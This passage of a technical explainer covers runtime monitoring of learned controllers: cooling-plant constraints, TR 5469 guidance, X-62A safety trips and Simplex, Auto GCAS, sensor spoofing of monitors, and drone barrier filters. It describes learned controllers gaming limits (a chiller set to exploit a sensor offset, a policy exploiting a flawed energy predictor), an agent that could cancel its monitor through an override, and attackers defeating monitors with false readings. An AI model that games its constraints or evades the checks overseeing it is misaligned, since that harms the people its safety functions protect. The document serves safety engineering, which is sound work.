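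Every command in this example is in range, so clipping leaves the 400 kW unchanged. A rate limit has no effect because the command is steady.

Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem. If the servers can produce as much as 600 kW, the minimum cooling would have to be 600 kW, which is also the maximum, so the controller couldn't vary the cooling at all. At night, when the servers might give off only 300 kW, the room would cool by 1.8 degrees a minute. No single range suits both conditions, because the right amount of cooling depends on how much heat the servers produce.

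A rate limit can increase the warming. Suppose the controller detects the problem and commands 500 kW of cooling, but the limit allows cooling to rise by only 10 kW a minute. The increase takes ten minutes. The excess heat averages 50 kW during that time and adds 30 MJ, so the room warms by another 3 degrees. With a limit of 50 kW a minute, it would warm by only 0.6 degrees.

In the trials, one rule protected the chillers by preventing them from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller therefore had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues instead used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers running.

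### Limits checked with a learned prediction

BCOOLER also had 24 constraints on sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature for the chilled water. These were meant to bound the system's state, and checking them in advance required predicting those readings.

Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, estimated the highest or lowest value that each reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. For a maximum, the software kept a command only if

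*average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit*

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ten networks. With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.2 and a spread of 0.5 give 44.7, so the command passes. If the networks disagree more and the spread is 1.0, the total is 45.2 and the software discards the command.

This limit is only partly fixed. The 45°F value stayed the same, but the team retrained the networks every day, so a command that passed one day could fail the next under the same conditions. The nearest equivalent on a gun would be a cutout cam recut every night. Luo and colleagues say the constraints hold only if the predictions are correct.

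The predictions were sometimes badly wrong. Early versions of the networks often gave the same prediction for every proposed command, so they could not distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one. The conventional controller had produced most of the early data, and many of its commands hardly varied, so a network could predict the readings well from the state of the plant alone. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected. They fixed it mainly by choosing the networks' inputs more carefully.

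Searching for the command with the lowest energy use can also magnify the effect of small prediction errors. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 candidates would make the water too warm, and prediction errors let through one in a thousand of those. That leaves 20 bad commands. Because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce, the remaining command with the lowest energy use may well be one of the 20. The chance of choosing a bad command could then be far higher than one in a thousand.

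BCOOLER sometimes operated right at a limit. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F. This obeyed the limit and saved energy. But the limit applied to the pipe sensor's reading, so if that sensor was the faulty one, the water was really at 47°F and over the limit.

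The researchers also found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a sensor reports in Celsius, for example, an upper limit of 45 meant as Fahrenheit does not take effect until the water reaches 113°F.

BCOOLER met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them until the researchers and Trane corrected the limits. This is a reasonable result for a cooling system in which small violations are acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the controller will always meet the constraints.

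The system also had a simpler safeguard that ended AI control automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Trane's staff then had to flip a switch to turn AI control back on. Training could not change this test where it used an actual reading. The safeguard could limit how long the learned controller kept the water too warm, but it could not prevent this because it acted only after the reading had crossed the limit. The conventional controller that took over did not always meet the constraints either.

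Other researchers try to train the learned controller itself to stay within the limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a controller for four chillers at an Australian university, with a reward designed to encourage it to obey hard constraints. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a simulator for testing such controllers, includes a task that tests whether a program can learn to use only one or two of three available chillers. A program that learns this rule will probably need less correction, but a separate line of code that rejects any request for three chillers would enforce the rule even if the program hadn't learned it.

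### What the safety standards recommend

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report usually called TR 5469. It provides guidance, not requirements, and extends the approach of IEC 61508 to systems that contain AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

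TR 5469 describes two main ways to supervise AI with conventional technology. One is a simple, verified backup controller that takes over when the main controller nears a limit. The other is a supervision function that restricts the AI's commands to a safe range.

The guidance warns that simple output limits can be so restrictive that the AI merely imitates the limiter, as in the room with minimum cooling set at 600 kW, and that limiting the output according to the input is usually unsuitable for systems that take time to respond. For these systems, it recommends methods that account for the current state and how it will change. The supervisor must act while the system can still reach a safe condition. In the overheating room, if the backup needs three minutes to start and the temperature must stay below 27°C, the supervisor must switch to the backup by the time the room reaches 25.2°C. If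 the heat rises to 600 kW while the learned controller still supplies 400 kW of cooling, the room warms twice as fast and reaches 28.8°C before the backup starts. The switching temperature therefore depends on the assumed maximum heat.

TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI, but developers then have to consider how independent the monitor is of the system it checks. BCOOLER's prediction check had little such independence because the same set of networks predicted both the energy savings and the temperatures.

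The guidance also classifies AI by its role. Levels A and B cover AI that is part of a safety system or used to develop one. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because designers have sufficiently separated the two.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its system at level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic.

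A cooling controller is harder to classify because it can change how often a separate safety device is needed. Suppose a separate thermostat cuts the power to the servers if the room gets too hot, and has a 1 percent chance of being broken when needed. If the room overheats once in ten years, the thermostat will fail to prevent damage about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves energy by running the room warmer, and the room then overheats once a year, the thermostat will fail to prevent damage about once in 100 years, even though it is no less reliable than before.

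That influence seems to put the controller at level C. But TR 5469 allows learning during operation only at level D, and daily retraining on live data seems to count as such learning. A controller like BCOOLER might have to stop retraining if people's safety depended on the thermostat. However, the classification is only an example, and a slightly overheated building usually affects only comfort.

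The British Standards Institution lists TR 5469 as current. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, and its scope explicitly includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Comments on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The German standards institute DIN lists the first part as a project. The new documents will have to address how engineers can verify machine-learned components in safety-critical systems, which Ladkin (2024) calls an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

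## The X-62A aircraft: automatic takeover from a learned pilot

A backup controller for a fighter jet may have only a second or two to take over, far less than the three minutes the backup in the overheating room took to start. Since December 2022, US test crews have let learned policies, which they call agents, fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to run experimental flight software. If an agent brings the aircraft close to any of more than 200 fixed limits, a safety system from the 1990s disconnects it, steadies the jet and hands control to a human pilot.

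### Twenty-one test flights

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran most of the early tests under its Air Combat Evolution programme. It chose dogfighting, close-range combat between aircraft, as a hard test of whether pilots could trust a learned controller. The agents learned mainly in simulation. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one developer describes training by reinforcement learning over millions of simulated dogfights a day.

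In 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. But the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to programme officials cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent trained without such rules has no reason to avoid overloading the airframe, so some of its winning moves might have damaged a real jet. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

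In the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports 21 test flights in less than a year and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is probably their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles an hour, although Defense News gives it as the speed of the aircraft. At that closing speed, the jets would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

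Software changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers did not have to verify the learned controller from scratch each time, which would hardly have been possible, because the system that guarded the aircraft stayed the same. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the design of this system let one team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

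### Where the limits were

The agents' training included some of the limits. According to a Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with rules on the flight envelope (the speeds, angles and loads the aircraft can safely handle), on collisions, and on where they could fire. When pilots complained that early agents closed in too fast for a gunshot, Shield AI's engineers added a limit on closing speed to the training, and the agents improved. Shield AI's target was "near-zero" safety violations, which does not guarantee that an agent will never break a rule.

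The X-62A also had its own separate limits, called safety trips. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned agents but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He rated every test as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

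Another piece of software connected the agents to the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, the university research laboratory that developed it, says it implemented safety protocols and the rules for practice combat. Safety pilots on board could also switch the agent off independently.

| Where the limit was | What it covered | Could retraining the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's training | Structural loads, collisions, closing speed, firing rules | Yes |
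| Software connecting the agent to the aircraft | Safety protocols and practice-combat rules | No, though engineers revised the software between flights |
| Safety trips | More than 200 limits on the aircraft's flight | No |
| Safety pilots | Anything that looked dangerous to them | No |

Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet among the "knock-it-off" criteria for ending a practice fight, but does not say whether software or a pilot enforced them.

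Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips acted or what the agents would have done without them.

Later tests used real sensors. In April 2026, as part of a programme called HAVE HEAT, agents used data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft to fly 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within operating limits set by their users. Kohler's Air Force report, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not list the rules or give results for them, so the 27 intercepts are not evidence that the new rules worked.

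### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this general arrangement Simplex. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

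A flight controller is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a particular turn is the right one. Simplex therefore checks something easier:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
4. If the backup could not recover, the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over.

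The backup can recover the aircraft from only some of the states that look safe. An aircraft diving steeply 50 metres above the ground has not yet crashed, but the backup can no longer save it. The system must therefore switch to the backup while recovery is still possible.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and handles a wide range of conditions well. Its secondary controller uses rules from the older Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region the secondary one can handle.

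Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite any fault the designers have assumed could occur. The complex controller can be anything. One of Sha's examples is a hospital patient who controls their own morphine pump.

ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers such arrangements for aircraft. Under it, developers surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts, and the handling of their inputs, need the level of assurance that the complex function cannot provide. The X-62A's trips resemble this arrangement, except that a person completes the recovery. That is not possible on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that learned agents have also flown. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL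 AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* mentions a "multi-layer safety framework" for that jet.

### A takeover system with a record

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the best-documented record of such takeovers. Here the unverified controller is the human pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that the system monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up without any action by the pilot.

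The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Popular Science describes two of these cases, in which pilots lost consciousness on separate flights over Nevada in 2020 and survived because the software took over. In one case it engaged at about 2,600 feet.

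A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS also has an override, so a pilot who is awake can overrule it. Engineers who replaced the pilot with a learned agent would have to prevent the agent from using the override. Otherwise the agent could cancel the limit, and Sha's first property would no longer hold.

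### Working out when to switch

The height at which a takeover must begin follows from simple geometry. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees below the horizontal at 200 metres a second, and the backup pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g, or four times that of gravity. The jet follows an arc of a circle with radius

*r = speed² / acceleration = 200² / (4 × 9.81) = 1,019 metres*

and by the time it is level it has lost

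*r × (1 − cos 30°) = 137 metres*

During a one-second delay before the pull-up starts, the jet loses another 100 metres, because it is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres a second. The backup must therefore take over no lower than 237 metres.

This also explains what Gray described. The jet continues the same dive for the first second after the switch, and even a perfect recovery that starts at exactly 237 metres ends at ground level.

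The height depends heavily on the angle of the dive:

| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up (metres) | Lost in a one-second delay (metres) | Switching height (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 35 | 52 | 87 |
| 30° | 137 | 100 | 237 |
| 45° | 299 | 141 | 440 |
| 60° | 510 | 173 | 683 |

A single minimum height would work badly. If the designers set it at 683 metres, the backup would interrupt harmless level flight at 600 metres. If they set it at 237 metres, the backup would take over too late in any dive much steeper than 30 degrees. A firing cutout cam needed only a gun's train and elevation to allow or block firing, but this monitor needs at least height, speed and dive angle.

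The calculation assumes constant speed, level wings, flat ground and a pull-up that reaches full strength at once. "Net" means after subtracting gravity, so the pilot would feel nearly 5 g. A jet that was upside down would first have to roll over, which takes two seconds at 90 degrees a second. It would lose another 200 metres in that time, even if the dive got no steeper. The jet also travels 683 metres forward during the delay and pull-up, and ground that rises at 5 degrees would be 60 metres higher by then. A real system needs a margin beyond these allowances.

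### Recoverable states in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested a more general version of this calculation on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as recoverable if the simulated flight breaks no limit on the way and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain. In outline,

*margin = the smaller of (closest approach to any limit during the manoeuvre) and (how safely the manoeuvre ends)*

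and the state is recoverable if the margin is zero or more. Engineers do not have to list the recoverable states in advance, which would be impractical for a model with eight variables.

For an aircraft approaching the edge of its permitted airspace, the backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. The radius of such a turn is

*speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))*

At 200 metres a second and a bank of 75 degrees, the turn radius is about 1,090 metres and the turn requires 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit that the researchers set. If the limit were 2 g, the steepest bank in a level turn would be 60 degrees and the radius would grow to 2,350 metres, so the aircraft would have to start turning more than twice as far from the boundary. Tightening one limit can therefore create states from which the aircraft cannot avoid violating another.

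Guardrails mixed the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrank, rather than switching abruptly. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between these limits, but it bobbed up and down near them as the pilot's and software's commands opposed each other. Other designs correct single commands without any takeover.

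Guardrails passed all 14 of its tests over five flights, with human pilots deliberately trying to break the limits. Those tests were demanding, but a learned agent can change its commands much faster than a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired this kind of filter with a learned controller for the X-62A, but only in simulation and with a controller that had learned just to fly straight and level.

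The flights also showed the difference between an output bound and a state bound. To enforce the g limit, the software clipped the command at 4 g. Its model of the aircraft predicted that this would keep the real load below 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded less smoothly than the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest commanding slightly less than the limit or using a more detailed model.

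### What the monitor must be able to observe

Every switching height in the table is based on the assumption that the monitor's height reading is accurate. If the altimeter reads 50 metres too high, the takeover at an indicated 237 metres starts at a true height of 187 metres, which is too low to keep the jet from hitting the ground.

A margin can cover ordinary sensor errors. If an altimeter is almost never wrong by more than 20 metres, the designers can have the automatic system take over 20 metres higher. But a broken sensor, or an attacker who controls the reading, can produce an error larger than any margin.

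Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, analyses this problem for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where some measurements come from customers' handsets. The argument relies on finding two sequences of events, one safe and one dangerous, that give the monitor identical readings. Any monitor, whatever its software, must then either interrupt the safe sequence or miss the dangerous one.

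If one of two altimeters reads 600 metres and the other 200, for example, the monitor cannot determine which is false. With three altimeters, at most one of them false, the two that agree must be right. In general, to withstand *q* false sensors, a monitor must still be able to work out the answer after losing any 2*q* of them. Three altimeters meet this condition for one false reading, because any one of them is enough to give the height.

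The monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft is in a recoverable state. Over flat ground, for example, it does not need the heading. Al-Eryani shows that requiring only this, rather than the aircraft's full state, can let a system withstand more false sensors.

If there are too few sensors, a cautious monitor can act on the worst state that fits the readings. If two altimeters read 600 and 200 metres, it would assume 200. It would not miss a dangerous dive, but an attacker could repeatedly make it take over when nothing was wrong. A better solution is to give the monitor sensors that no attacker can reach, and enough of them to determine the aircraft's state on their own. It then does not matter how many of the other sensors give false readings. The extra ion chamber that the Halifax clinic fitted to its Therac-25 had a similar advantage, since it worked whatever the turntable's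 position.

False readings are especially dangerous when the takeover itself can cause harm. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The system relied on one reading of that angle, which Lala (2019) identifies as a single point of failure. Each activation moved the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a false reading activated the system in aircraft that had been flying normally.

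### When the backup cannot recover

The backup also has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. Suppose damage to the wings halves the pull-up in the example to a net 2 g. The jet then needs 273 metres to level out instead of 137. A monitor that still switches at 237 metres leaves only 137 metres after the delay, so the jet crashes even though the sensors, the monitor and the switch all worked.

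Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge this weakness in *RSimplex*. Simplex protects against software faults, but physical damage can change how the aircraft responds, and the backup may not suit the changed aircraft. They propose a more robust version for cases where software faults and physical damage occur together.

A damaged aircraft may even need the complex controller more than the simple one. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby compares the monitor to a guardrail and considers removing the monitor so that an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself in flight, can save a damaged aircraft. He concludes that engineers would then have to verify the adaptive controller. With Simplex, engineers can avoid verifying the complex controller only while the simple one can rescue the aircraft.

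A backup that almost never runs can also have an undetected failure, like the pins at Lohatla, so it needs regular testing. The X-62A has an advantage because its trips had been in use for more than two decades before an agent flew it.

### Time to act

Delay affects the guarantee as it affected the margin on the 40-mm guns. The monitor needs time to read its sensors and decide, and the control surfaces need time to move. Precautions against false readings can add to the delay. If the monitor collects half a second of readings before acting on them, the jet in the 30-degree dive loses another 50 metres.

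There is less time to avoid another aircraft than to avoid the ground. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, and only one of them turns away, at 4 g. It needs about four seconds to move 1,000 feet to the side. With a one-second delay, the takeover must begin when the jets are about 8,600 feet apart. If the monitor triggered the takeover at 1,000 feet, about half a second would remain before the collision.

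The jets in the 2023 dogfights could pass much closer than 8,600 feet because they were not on a collision course. But if one had turned towards the other at the last moment, no takeover could have restored the full 1,000 feet of separation. Unlike the ground, the other aircraft can move, so the number of recoverable states depends on what its pilot might do. Singletary and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Guardrails would need an evasive manoeuvre as its backup and a continuous measurement of the distance to the other aircraft.

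## Drone separation: filtering a learned policy's commands

The X-62A's safety trips take control from its learned pilot, whereas an action filter checks each command a learned policy proposes and replaces only those that break a rule. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested such a filter on simulated delivery drones whose satellite-derived positions were wrong. The filter did not measurably change how often the drones came too close. When the researchers instead gave the policy deliberately pessimistic positions and left its commands alone, near-collisions fell by about 90 percent.

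### Drones that can change only their speed

The simulated drones cannot leave their fixed routes, which are each about 10 kilometres long and cross and merge. Every drone runs the same learned policy, which chooses once a second whether to slow down by 2.57 metres a second (5 knots), hold speed, or speed up by the same amount. The drones cruise at 20 metres a second and must stay between 7.5 and 36 metres a second, so they cannot stop and wait.

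The drones are supposed to stay at least 100 metres apart. Zongo and Wei count any closer approach as a near mid-air collision, so the drones in many of the near-collisions they report may have been far from touching. The policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it accurate positions, and there it rarely let drones come within 100 metres of each other.

Position data are less reliable in practice. Each drone works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it to the others. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on training the policy, puts the errors caused by signals bouncing off city buildings at 10 to 60 metres. Even a drone with a perfect receiver would get wrong positions for its neighbours if their receivers were faulty.

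Zongo and Wei always chose errors that hid the danger. The errors could shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres a second, scaled by a severity R between 0 and 1. At R = 0.5, two drones 150 metres apart on the same route could appear to be 210 metres apart.

### Control barrier functions

The safe set is the collection of states that a safety rule permits. It is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that it is enough to check the edge of the set, because a system that never heads outward there cannot leave.

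A control barrier function extends this check to the interior of the safe set. It assigns each state a number, h, which is zero at the edge of the set and positive inside it. From every safe state, some available command must keep h from falling faster than a limit that shrinks as h approaches zero. The system can therefore approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer.

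For two drones, Zongo and Wei use

*h = distance² − 100² + α × (relative position · relative velocity)*

The dot product in the brackets equals the distance multiplied by the speed at which the drones are moving apart, so it is negative when they are closing. The constant α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed counts. The filter accepts an action if

*h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)*

With γ at 0.2, h can lose at most a fifth of its value each second. From 5,000, it could fall to 4,000 after one second, 3,200 after two, and about 540 after ten, but it would never reach zero.

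Each second, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the policy's proposed action.
2. It estimates the most dangerous positions and speeds that fit the readings, given an assumed maximum error.
3. It predicts h one second ahead for each of the three possible actions.
4. Of the actions that pass the test, it selects the one closest to the proposal. If none passes, it selects the one with the highest predicted h.

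Suppose a drone is 150 metres behind another on the same route and closing at 10 metres a second. If the readings are accurate and α is 5 seconds, h is 12,500 − 7,500 = 5,000, and its next value must be at least 4,000.

| Action of the drone behind | Closing speed (metres a second) | Distance after one second (metres) | Next h | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 7.43 | 142.57 | About 5,030 | Yes |
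| Hold speed | 10 | 140 | 2,600 | No |
| Speed up | 12.57 | 137.43 | About 250 | No |

If the policy proposes holding speed, the filter changes the command to slowing down. All three actions would leave h above zero for the next second, so the filter intervenes before the drones reach the edge of the safe set.

### Correcting the positions instead of the command

The second method, which Zongo and Wei call observation filtering, makes the same pessimistic estimate but gives it to the policy as if it were the real traffic. The policy then chooses an action, and nothing checks it. The assumed maximum error is a setting called R_max. When R_max is 0.7, the estimate moves each drone in the example 42 metres towards the other, so the policy responds as if the other drone were 66 metres away instead of 150.

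Each test episode had about 65 drones, and the researchers ran 100 episodes for each setting. With R_max at 0.7, the near-collisions per episode were:

| Severity of the errors (R) | Policy alone | Policy given pessimistic positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

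The average closest approach also rose, from 250 to 375 metres. Zongo and Wei did not measure how much the extra caution delayed the flights.

Pessimism seems to have increased near-collisions when the positions were accurate. The rates of 0.02 and 0.08 come from only about 2 and 8 near-collisions, and if the true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. But with accurate positions, an R_max of 1.0 also raised the rate above the policy's own, so the effect is probably real. A drone that brakes for a nonexistent threat may get in the way of the one behind it.

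An R_max of 0.1 gave little protection once R reached 0.25. The method therefore works well only if somebody has a fairly good idea of how large the errors will be.

At every R_max, near-collision rates with the action filter were statistically indistinguishable from those with the policy alone. At R_max values up to 0.7, the filter seldom changed a command because the policy's commands usually passed the test already. At 1.0 and with small errors, it overrode nearly every command without making the drones safer.

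### Why overriding the policy did not help

Zongo and Wei blame the filter's one-second horizon. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds, and replacing one command can spoil the rest of the sequence. Giving the policy pessimistic positions makes it start the sequence earlier but leaves the sequence intact.

The effect of α supports this explanation. A larger α makes the filter react to closing drones that the policy would have separated anyway. It also magnifies errors in the closing speed. At 150 metres, an error of 1 metre a second changes h by 150 when α is 1 second and by 3,000 when α is 20 seconds. The action filter did best at 1 second, came close to the unfiltered rate at 10 and was worse than no filter at 20. The pessimistic positions worked about equally well at every value of α. So the action filter failed to help partly because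 of how the researchers tuned it.

The comparison also changes both where the method intervenes and how far ahead it looks. Zongo and Wei did not test an action filter that looks further ahead, so their results cannot show that correcting commands is the wrong approach. They acknowledge that barrier-based filters can work when engineers train the barrier and the policy together, and that their own filter had only three coarse actions to choose from.

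Checking only one step ahead can work if the safe states have been worked out beforehand. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify a set of safe states for a one-tenth-scale racing car. A separate program then proved, for a model of the car, that a simple backup controller would keep it inside that set. On the track, the filter only has to check whether the next state is still in the set. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time with its normal controller, four times with the backup alone, and never with the filter.

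There were only five runs, and the filter also braked when the car was about to leave the set, so the proof may not explain all of the success. The proof also assumes that the model matches the car exactly. Still, the result casts doubt on whether one-step checking itself was the drone filter's main weakness.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that filters with fixed, hand-tuned settings are often too cautious for the controllers they are attached to. They try to fix this by training the filter and controller together. Training can change how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it can't move the edge, which engineers set.

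### Testing the guarantee

Zongo and Wei say that the action filter has one advantage, a guarantee that does not depend on the policy. The observation filter would not stop a policy that responded to pessimistic positions by speeding up. A regulator that requires proof might therefore prefer the action filter despite its results.

The guarantee applies to the rule in the code, however, which is not quite the 100-metre rule. With α at 5 seconds, the smallest distance at which h is not negative depends on how fast the two drones are closing:

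| Motion of two drones on the same line | Smallest distance with h ≥ 0 (metres) |
|---|---|
| Moving apart at 10 metres a second | 78 |
| Keeping the same distance | 100 |
| Closing at 10 metres a second | 128 |
| Closing at 20 metres a second | 162 |

Two drones 90 metres apart and separating at 10 metres a second have already broken the stated rule, but their h is

*90² − 100² + 5 × 90 × 10 = 2,600*

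which is the same as for drones 140 metres apart and closing at 10. The code counts both pairs as safe.

This gap matters less if the drones start far enough apart. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) studies limits on quantities that a command affects only indirectly, as a speed command affects distance. It shows that the guarantee then covers the states that lie in several sets at once, which for the drones are those where h is not negative and the distance is at least 100 metres. A pair that meets both conditions at the start and passes the test at every step continues to meet both. The filter cannot guarantee 100 metres for a pair that starts closer, or that gets closer because the positions were wrong.

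Passing the test at every step may also be impossible. Suppose the drone behind is 150 metres away but closing at 16 metres a second. Then h is 500, so the pair is in the safe set. Even if the drone behind slows down, h falls to about −520 in the next second, and the other two actions are worse. A control barrier function must, by definition, allow an acceptable command in every safe state, so this h does not fully qualify for drones that can change speed by only 2.57 metres a second at a time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this pair, although they would probably be fine, because if the drone behind kept slowing, the gap would stop shrinking at about 108 metres.

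Zongo and Wei found that the filter rejected every action in only a negligible fraction of decisions, and concluded that an acceptable action always exists. But most decisions presumably occur when no other drone is close, so a tiny fraction of all decisions could still be a large fraction of the dangerous ones.

The pessimistic estimate can also go wrong at short range. Suppose two drones appear 100 metres apart and R_max is 1.0. The published formula moves each one 60 metres towards the other, which puts them 20 metres past each other. Code that follows the formula literally will make a closing pair look as if it is moving apart.

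*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, lists five conditions that forward invariance requires: a safe starting state, a valid barrier, an accurate model of the motion, feasible commands and consistent timing. The drone filter meets some of these conditions only some of the time. It does guarantee an output bound, which means that whenever at least one action passes the coded test at the estimated positions, the drone receives an action that passes. Keeping the real drones 100 metres apart is a state bound, which also requires all the other conditions.

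### Filters that hide a bad policy

An effective filter can make a bad controller look good, as the Therac-20's interlocks did for its software. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Wang (2027) calls this "filter masking" and tries to measure it in simulated building heating. The method compares how far the controller's proposed command would have taken the temperature outside its limits with how far the executed command did, and records how much each protective layer changed the command.

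The clearest case was a conventional rule-based controller, whose average violation fell from 0.736 before filtering to 0.302 afterwards. Anyone who saw only the second figure would have thought the controller was much better than it was.

The six learned policies had the opposite pattern. One went from 0.048 before filtering to 0.316 afterwards, so by this measure the protective layers made its commands worse. The likely reason is that one layer, a runtime guard, kept pumps and valves within combinations found in past operating data and did not enforce the temperature limits. In one policy, this guard accounted for 85 percent of the correction.

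One learned controller used about 590 kilowatt-hours per simulated day with the guard on and 2.6 million with it off. The controller had learned to minimise a neural network's prediction of energy use, and without the guard it chose combinations of commands for which the prediction was badly wrong. Wang recommends testing with the guard off, which in practice means testing in a simulator.

Whether masking begins during training depends partly on how engineers include the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes treating the filter as part of the policy, which makes the policy being trained safe by construction, from treating it as part of the environment, which may leave the policy's own proposals unsafe.

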